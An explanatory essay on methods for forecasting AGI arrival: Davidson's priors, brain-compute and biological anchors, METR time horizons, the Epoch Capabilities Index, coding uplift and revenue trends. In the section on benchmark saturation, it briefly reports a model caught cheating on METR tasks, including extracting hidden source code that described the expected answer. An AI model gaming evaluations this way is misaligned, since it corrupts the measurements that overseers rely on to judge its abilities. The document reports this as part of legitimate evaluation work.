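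The size of the drop also depends on how firmly the forecaster held the original estimate. Davidson represents this by the number of virtual successes, v, which makes the chance on the next trial 1 / (X + n/v). Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 (X = 100) and researchers then fail for 50 years (n = 50). With v = 0.1, the yearly chance falls to 1/600, which seems an overreaction to failures that were never very surprising. With v = 10, it falls only to 1/105. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

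The starting date is also debatable. Counting from 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a machine with the brain's computing power, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%, but this treats a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year in the 1990s. If each year is instead weighted by its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as 139 modern years, and the estimate is 3.1%.

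AGI could also be impossible. If this is given a 20% chance at the outset, as Davidson tried, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036, while the far more optimistic 1/10 gives a slightly lower chance, 5.9%. This is because someone who expected AGI within a decade or so, and has waited 64 years, should suspect that it can't be done. In the 1/10 case, the chance that AGI is impossible rises from 20% to 67%.

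### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort in a growing field. Davidson rejected the natural alternative, treating each researcher-year as a trial, because it concentrates most of the probability in a few decades if the number of researchers grows exponentially. Even after a thousand years of growing effort and constant failure, the estimated chance of success in the next year would be as high as ever.

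He instead defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000. This definition suits a forecaster whose uncertainty about the difficulty spans several factors of ten. It also follows from Charles Jones's standard economic equation for research, if each 1% improvement in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI.

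A field that grows at a steady rate has the same number of these trials every year, so the change matters only if AI research grows faster than the research behind the original estimate. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, while research effort in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. At those rates, one year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many 1% rises as a year in a typical field. Multiplying both n and m by 2.5 gives about 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4% for calendar years.

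Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute used to train a single AI system. To do this, he had to convert between compute and researcher-years. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, fell 44-fold in seven years. It halved five and a half times in a period when total researcher-years would have roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treated five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years.

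Davidson started the count at $1 of computation in 1956. By 2020 a dollar bought 10^11 times as much, and the training run for OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Together these increases make 59 doublings of computation. At his exchange rate, a typical field would need about 193 years for the equivalent growth in research. He expected computation to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. The growth from 2020 to 2036 would then equal about 37 more years of research in a typical field if the largest run cost $100 million, or about 69 if it cost $100 billion. The formula gives 7% for the first case and 12% for the second, or about 10% on average. Estimates based on biology, described below, raised his central figure for compute to 15%.

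Davidson's overall estimate combined all three kinds of trial, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives the central probabilities for later dates as about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, so the median date was after 2100.

The formula is easy to rerun from the end of 2026, with 70 failed years so far and ten years to forecast. The compute version also requires the size of the largest training run. Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and growth of 4.5-fold a year since then would put the largest run at a little over 10^27 FLOP now. The table uses 10^27 and assumes that compute keeps growing at this rate and the number of researchers grows 11% a year.

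| Kind of trial | Chance by end of 2036, as of end of 2020 | As of end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year, Laplace's rule | 20% | 12% |
| Calendar year, 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1% rise in researcher-years | 8% | 5% |
| 1% rise in training compute, without biology | 10% | 12% |

Nearly all of the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% is because six fewer years remain. The chance for a single year has barely changed, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The compute figure rises because training runs have grown much faster than Davidson cautiously projected.

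The rerun mainly shows how much the method leaves out. It counts six years of rapid progress in AI as six more failures, just as it would count six years in the 1970s. Davidson excluded all evidence about how close AI systems were to the goal, and said that the result should be a starting point to adjust in light of such evidence. The adjustment was arguably small in 2020, but in 2026 it is so large that the starting point hardly matters. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, far above the 3% starting point.

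### Whether there is a first trial

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the whole model worthless. The reader doubted that a "first trial" is clearly defined, let alone that it has a sensible probability that bears on every later trial. A constant chance of success also seems to imply that a failed trial brings researchers no closer to success.

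Another reader pointed out that Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments and would have succeeded sooner if he had tried carbonized cotton sooner, which looks much like a series of lottery tickets. The critic replied that Edison came in at the very end, and that the chance of success had been zero for a very long time before it rose steeply. Thousands of ancient Greeks could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light, because they had none of what it required. By the early nineteenth century, inventors had short-lived, expensive electric lamps, and the first patent for an incandescent bulb came about 40 years before Edison's.

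Davidson's defense is that the trials are only a convenience. The forecaster needs a set of beliefs about the total effort required, such as a 25% chance that a century is enough and a 50% chance that three centuries are. A forecaster can hold those beliefs without treating 1956 as a random trial. A trial can last a year or a month, as long as the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability to match. Davidson's calculations used increases of 0.01% rather than 1%.

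The complaint about a constant chance is partly a misreading of the model. The chance is constant but unknown, so each failure is a reason to think it is lower. The same reasoning applies more generally to the pattern that the longer something has lasted, the longer it tends to keep lasting. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord showed that this pattern can occur even if each thing has a constant risk of ending, provided nobody knows how large the risk is.

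In a model with several required steps, the chance of success starts near zero and rises, as the critic wanted. But as the previous section explained, using such a model raised Davidson's estimate only from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%. He argued that any other reasonable model would also stay within a factor of two if it kept the same assumptions about the original difficulty, the failures so far and the growth in effort, though he didn't consider the argument conclusive.

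This addresses the question of what counts as a trial, but not the problem raised by the light bulb example. An inventor in 1870 could see that the prerequisites were increasingly being met, and would have been foolish to forecast from the number of years since people first wanted better lamps. Davidson deliberately excluded that kind of knowledge, so his method is reasonable only for someone who doesn't have it.

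### How much computation the brain does

We can also estimate difficulty from biology. The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, so if we knew how much computation went into it, we might learn how much an AI needs.

Most of this work relies on an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). His main calculation counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which these cells communicate, and each handles 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce what each signal does, it would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second to match the brain.

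Carlsmith also checked this by comparing parts of the visual system with computer programs that do a similar job, and by calculating an upper limit from physics. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the most the brain can erase is between 10^21 and 10^22 bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more operations per second than that.

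He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used 10^20 to 10^21 for their 2043 forecast, which is close to the top of what he thought plausible.

These estimates cover only the computing power needed to run the equivalent of a brain. A computer that powerful still needs the right software, which Carlsmith warned might be very hard to create.

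### Cotra's anchors

Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), started from the computation needed to run a brain and tried to estimate the computation needed to train a comparable AI system. An anchor is a quantity from biology that might be close to the computation required for training.

The simplest anchor is a human childhood. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years (about 10^9 seconds). If an AI could learn as efficiently as a child, that much computation might be enough to train it. The other extreme is evolution, where an AI project would have to repeat the whole search that produced us. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries together did about 10^25 FLOP per second for about 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP in total.

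Cotra's anchors based on how neural networks learn fall between these extremes. She started from 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain and added a factor of ten because she expected artificial systems to be less efficient, which gives a network that runs at about 10^16 FLOP per second. Experiments with smaller networks suggest that one of that size would need several hundred trillion training examples. The compute needed for training also depends on how long each example lasts, meaning how much experience the network must go through before it can tell whether it did well. This is almost immediate for predicting the next word but might take a year for running a company. Training takes about 10^32 FLOP if each example lasts half a minute, about a thousand times as much if it lasts most of a working day, and about a million times as much if it lasts a year.

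The last anchor is based on the idea that the network might need only about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Such a network would be small, but Cotra assumed it would have to learn from very long examples, as evolution did.

| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| One human childhood | 5% |
| Neural network, examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
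| Neural network, examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

Each anchor has its own range of uncertainty. Adding the ranges with these weights gives a probability distribution for the compute that training would have required with 2020 algorithms.

To turn this into dates, Cotra projected three trends. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two or three years, and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of around 1% of a large country's economic output. Her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that developers can afford the required computation by then.

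Suppose the requirement in 2020 was 10^30 FLOP. If better algorithms halved it every two and a half years, it would fall to about 10^28 by 2036. GPT-3's training run got about 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar, so if computation became a hundred times cheaper by 2036, the run would cost just under $2 billion, which is affordable. If the requirement in 2020 was instead 10^35 FLOP, the run would cost about $180 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year, and would have to wait for further improvements in prices and algorithms. Cotra's distribution covers both cases, and the median arrival date came out at around 2050.

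Davidson used some of these quantities to choose first-trial probabilities for compute. Assuming an even chance of success by the time training runs reached the childhood figure gave a 12% probability of AGI by 2036. Assuming an even chance only by the evolution figure gave about 18%, even though that assumption makes AGI look much harder. The probability was higher because the count of failures started later. For the evolution version, Davidson assumed that nobody could succeed with less than 10^21 FLOP, the computation a brain does in about two weeks, since developers would need to run an AGI at least that long to find its faults. Training runs had passed that level only recently, so there were few failures to count. For the childhood version, he counted from 1956, and by 2020 training runs had come close to the childhood figure without producing AGI.

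### Equal chances for every factor of ten

Once we have a figure by which success seems very likely, we can use a simpler calculation. As described in the first section, Cotton-Barratt models a problem of unknown difficulty with a log-uniform distribution, which gives every factor of ten the same chance. There are good reasons to use this distribution when the difficulty is uncertain by many factors of ten.

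One reason is that a forecaster who claims to know nothing about a problem's difficulty shouldn't end up nearly certain that it is very hard. Suppose the problem needs between a thousand and a billion researcher-years. If every number in that range is equally likely, there is a 90% chance that it needs more than 100 million. Spreading the chance evenly over factors of ten avoids this, and gives the same answer whether one counts in researcher-years or researcher-months.

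Cotton-Barratt argued in *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2014) that progress in many fields rises roughly with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. We should expect this pattern if a field contains many problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over factors of ten, so it is also some evidence for that spread.

Davidson's own framework handles an upper limit poorly because it always leaves some chance of extreme difficulty. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs more than 10^20 FLOP and 90% sure that it needs less than 10^40. If each factor of ten counts as a trial, the framework can fit those beliefs only by giving a probability of more than 50% that AGI needs less than 10^23 FLOP. The log-uniform distribution avoids this problem. It also raises the chance of success at the next factor of ten after each failure, whereas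 Davidson's framework lowers it.

Davidson assigned a 4% probability to each of the 20 factors of ten from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP. The remaining 20% covered the possibilities that AGI needs more computation than evolution used or is impossible. Starting from 2020, this gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending on the largest run reached $100 million, and 29% if it reached $100 billion.

The largest run in 2026, at 10^27 FLOP, has used up six of the 20 factors of ten and their 24% of the probability, leaving 76%. The chance that the next tenfold increase is enough is 4 / 76, or 5.3%. A thousandfold increase has a 16% chance. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year until the end of 2036, it would cover another six and a half factors of ten, with a 34% chance of reaching AGI. The growth rate matters far more than the exact size of today's largest run, since starting from 3 × 10^26 FLOP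 instead would change the 34% by less than one percentage point. Ten years at that rate would multiply training compute more than three million times, and chip production and investment both seem unlikely to grow enough to support that.

Software makes a larger difference. If the range refers to compute used with 2020 algorithms, as Cotra's did, later improvements in algorithms count as extra compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, near the middle of the first section's range for general text and knowledge tests, six years of improvements are worth about three factors of ten. Developers have then already passed nine of the 20 factors, and each of the remaining 11 has a chance of 4 / 64, or 6.3%. If compute and software both keep growing as before, developers would get through all 11 by about the end of 2036, for a total chance of 69%. Counting effective compute instead of raw compute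 therefore doubles the answer, without any change in beliefs about biology.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AIs use resources so differently that the amount one consumes is no guide to the amount the other needs. For example, the brain runs on 20 watts, but this doesn't imply that AGI must also need 20 watts, or that it should have arrived as soon as engineers could supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky thought the brain's computation was an equally poor guide to how much computation AGI would need.

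How much compute an AI needs depends on what its designers know. They might need very little if they understood intelligence well enough, but even evolution's 10^41 FLOP might not be enough if they didn't understand it at all. Cotra allowed for this by assuming that the requirement halves every few years. Yudkowsky objected that the largest gains come from new methods, whose arrival nobody can predict, and that the methods of 2020 would probably not be the ones that produced AGI. The history of AGI forecasts also supported his doubts. Moravec's failed forecast for 2010 had also relied on the brain's computing power, and Cotra's median was 30 years away, which is about how far off people have tended to put AGI regardless of when they made the forecast.

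Yudkowsky thought that neither he nor Cotra knew the date, and he did not offer a better distribution. If he had to say which way her forecast was wrong, he would say it was too late.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting limits than for picking a year. He argued that developers might well find a cheaper route than any of the anchors, but if they could afford even the expensive routes within the century, it was hard to argue that AGI was many centuries away. This is a weaker claim than a median of 2050, and Yudkowsky's argument weakens it much less, because finding a cheaper method would make the median too late but leave the upper limit valid.

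Cotra's defenders can also say that compute differs from wattage, because giving the same kind of network more compute has repeatedly made it more capable, while giving it more electricity for the same computation would not. That is a good reason to measure effort in compute, but not to expect the threshold to be at a number taken from biology. The evidence since then for a biological threshold is mixed. The largest training runs now use about a thousand times the childhood figure, and they have not produced AGI by Davidson's definition. But if the AI Futures Project is right about the next year or two, the requirement, at least in raw compute, will turn out to be far above the childhood figure and far below the 10^32 FLOP for even the brain-sized network that needs the least compute.

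### What evolution's success tells us

Even when used as an upper limit, the evolution anchor assumes that a search on the scale of Earth's history can be expected to produce human-level intelligence. The only evidence for this is that it happened once, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) why that is weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion billion. In a large enough universe, it would still evolve somewhere, and the creatures there would see that evolution had succeeded on their planet, just as we do. Anyone who can ask how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, so our planet's success does not tell us whether such success is common. This is an observation selection effect. The total effort needed to find intelligence by evolution may therefore include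 the failed searches on all the other planets.

How much this matters depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is unsettled. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers. This favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, so most of the original argument still holds. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers that actually exist. Our existence is then no evidence against a theory on which intelligence is very rare, as long as the theory predicts some observers.

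Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that depends less on this choice. Octopuses and crows both solve fairly complicated problems. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect does not explain octopuses' intelligence. Evolution seems to have produced clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems more than once. This does not show how hard it was to get from clever animals to humans.

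The physicist Brandon Carter showed that if a planet must pass several extremely unlikely steps within a limited time, then on the planets that succeed, the steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over that time, however unlikely each one was. Earth has had life for around four billion years, but our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago, which is suspiciously recent for a step of this kind to have happened since. Any such steps are more likely to have come earlier, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells, and AI developers don't have to repeat those.

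In the log-uniform calculation, if evolution would have needed a million planets like ours to produce human-level intelligence once, the upper end of the range moves from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. The chance that the next tenfold increase in raw compute is enough then falls from 5.3% to 3.8%. If evolution would have needed 10^20 planets, the chance is 2.3%. Even an enormous selection effect only about halves the near-term probability, because most of the extra difficulty lies at compute levels far above what developers could afford in either case.

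## Estimating difficulty from what current systems can do

Neither Davidson's method nor Cotra's makes much use of what AI systems can already do. By 2025 those systems could do enough of a programmer's work for forecasters to measure it, and many of them switched to a simpler method. They pick a measure of present ability, decide what value the milestone needs, and extrapolate. If the measure doubles at a steady rate,

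months to go = doubling time × log2(value needed / value now)

where log2 of a number is how many doublings it takes to get there from 1. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so it takes a year if each doubling takes four months.

This method uses the first section's formula with a measure of ability in place of accumulated effort. The forecaster doesn't have to estimate how much effort the milestone needs or how much progress that effort produces, because the past growth of the measure already reflects both. But the forecaster must still assume that effort will keep growing roughly as it has.

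### METR's time horizon

Forecasters have used METR's time horizon more than any other measure. METR calculates it from over 200 tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization measures the time each task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI gets. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

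METR runs each AI six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, and one way to write it is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is roughly five times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. An AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 50-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

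A system with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may still succeed reliably at some of them and fail reliably at others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the change left the estimated long-run doubling time at 196 days but shortened the estimates for recent progress, from 165 days to 131 since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 since 2024. These rates lead to very different forecasts. The last column of the table extrapolates from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025.

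| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | About 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | About 40 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | About 115 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between these trends in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster trend was right (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

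### From a time horizon to a date

To forecast when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, a forecaster needs to estimate what time horizon it would have. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the required 80% time horizon from three years of human work to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the change moves the AC forecast about six months earlier.

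Kokotajlo had also cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the 80% horizon is now two hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, the months to go are as follows.

| 80% horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 64 | 46 |
| One year | 55 | 40 |

The faster doubling time shortens the forecast by more than a year, while the easier requirement shortens it by six to nine months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it applies to all ten or so doublings. Kokotajlo's median after the update was mid-2028, earlier than any estimate in the table, because the group's full model also allows the doublings to speed up.

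### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon depends on one organization's tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges the results of many benchmarks into a single score. A plain average would not work, since developers test their models on different benchmarks and a model that took only easy ones would look brilliant. Epoch AI therefore estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. It assumes that a model of ability C, on a benchmark of difficulty D, gets a score of

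1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. Model A takes both and scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one, so the hard one is two units harder. Model B takes only the hard one and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above A. An older model, C, takes only the easy one and scores 50%, which puts it two units below A. B is therefore three units above C, even though they share no benchmark, and we would expect B to score 95% on the easy one.

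This chaining lets the index continue after a benchmark becomes too easy, as long as some models have been tested on both the old benchmark and its replacement. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose about 14 points a year from September 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring roughly the same.

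Points on the index behave like doublings, so the forecaster extends a straight line instead of an exponential curve. With scores rising 14 points a year from 174, a milestone that needed a score of 200 would be just under two years away. But nobody has a good argument for 200 or any other threshold, because a score does not correspond to any particular piece of work.

The AI Futures Project mostly uses the index as a scale. It assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, and uses another measure to decide how many points the AC requires. In November, Lifland and colleagues also looked at how much each additional point speeds up software research. The effect of a point seems to have been growing. Extending that growth put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in December 2027 if they accepted employees' reports of the speed-up, and in July 2027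 if they assumed that AI had made no meaningful difference until a year before their analysis.

### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. It became the group's favorite measure in August 2026, mainly because it is much clearer what uplift an AC would provide than what time horizon it would have. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the forecaster extrapolates the excess over 1:

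months to go = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2x now and 20x at the AC, with the excess over 1x doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028. The table shows how that date changes if one of these numbers is wrong.

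| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 |

The 32x figure is the median from the group's full model, and moving the threshold that far adds less than four months to the forecast. The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, after a correction for one unusually strong model.

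Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the starting uplift. Anthropic's employees reported 4x in April 2026, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 4x instead of 1.04x brings the AC two and a half years closer. The formula is also very sensitive near 1x. Starting from 1.08x instead of 1.04x brings the AC five months closer, a difference in uplift that would be hard to detect in any realistic study of programmers.

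Comparing two AI models avoids the need for people to work without AI. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. That is a 1.8x speed-up between models released a few months apart. However, the pilot covered only one task and didn't measure how much Opus 4.6 helped compared with working without AI.

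### Revenue

Customers presumably pay more for AI that does more, so revenue is also a rough measure of ability. The AI Futures Project fits a curve to the leading AI developer's annualized revenue as a function of its ECI score, guesses what revenue a company would have when it first built an AC, and uses the curve to find the corresponding score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point increase in ECI score.

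Revenue is easy to measure and, unlike a benchmark score, has no ceiling. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for example, reached an annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. But revenue can rise without AI becoming more capable, because a company raises its margins or uses more of its computers to serve customers. Revenue also might not reflect an AC, since a company could build one and keep it for its own research.

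The group also expects growth to slow. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group's median estimate of the current growth rate was five- to sevenfold. If an AC needs ten times the present revenue, it is a year away at tenfold growth and about 17 months at fivefold growth.

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for the AC. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in advance, but the agreement is still weak evidence because he chose all three thresholds and already had a date in mind. The group admitted it might have leaned toward its existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift formula before choosing his own inputs for it.

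### Errors in the level and in the threshold

Moderate errors in METR's time horizons have little effect on the forecast date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons after allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date by about five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which might distort the trend as well.

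The threshold is a bigger problem. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is unclear what time horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Raising the threshold from one year of human work to ten adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 months if the doubling time stays at four months. That difference is tolerable, but it would be too large if progress slowed before reaching the threshold.

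### Whether the trend will continue

METR fits an exponential curve because it described the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because METR saw no sign of growth slowing. Growth could still become faster or slower than exponential. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the assumption about how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last can move the forecast for the first AC from 2028 to 2050.

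One reason to expect a slowdown is that some of the past doublings may have been unusually easy. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from data how hard tasks of each length are for AI, instead of assuming that every doubling in length adds the same difficulty. Two-minute tasks turned out to be almost as hard as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon doubled about six and a half times between a GPT-4 model of late 2023 (3.6 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), and nearly half of those doublings were in the easy range below 30 minutes.

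This weakens the case for the very fast doubling times, but progress did not slow down after AI left the easy range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and a year later Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon therefore doubled about every three months, with a range of two to five months because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. Developers had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of all compute. The reasoning is sound, since a company can raise that share from 1% to 50% only once. But there was little sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when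 the record ECI score was above the earlier trend.

Disagreement about the trend mostly affects the later dates. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's dates for a 10% chance of an AC all fell between January and June 2027. Their dates for a 90% chance were April 2030, October 2070 and January 2050, respectively.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a right answer that a computer can check, and most jobs have neither. METR points out that its human completion times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the code would be faster, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot do everything an experienced employee does in a day. METR also found that AI did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests on it. It expects horizons to differ by several factors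 of ten across all economically valuable tasks.

This doubt applies even to models that score highly on other benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its performance on research tasks inside AI companies. The in-house figures came from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a similar release from Google. Naam converted the same models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the in-house horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best models available in early September 2026, the converted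 horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure, which implies an in-house horizon of about 12 minutes.

If real work always lags behind the benchmarks by a factor of 33, the delay is five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's in-house horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer, and the delay grows with every doubling still needed.

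One objection to Naam's argument is that his horizons are conversions from another index, in a range that METR considers unreliable. Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and that some in-house tasks may have been impossible. Employees may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would keep its success rate down. And a forecaster who requires a one-year horizon has probably allowed for part of the gap, since few programming tasks take a year. Even so, Naam's figures are a good reason not to set the threshold at the length of an ordinary project.

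### When the benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when AI can do nearly all of it, and then it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. METR's tasks had almost reached this point by early 2026. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to make and to time. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best models' horizons passed through in 2025.

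More capable models also find more ways to cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated these attempts that it was of little use for extending the trend. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

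### Costa's audit

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data but became an audit of that data. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, up to August 12, 2026.

Costa wanted to relate training compute to time horizons, but only seven of the 62 systems had figures for both. Developers of closed models rarely disclose how much compute they use, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no METR horizon. The gaps are not random, so a forecaster can't safely treat the seven complete cases as typical.

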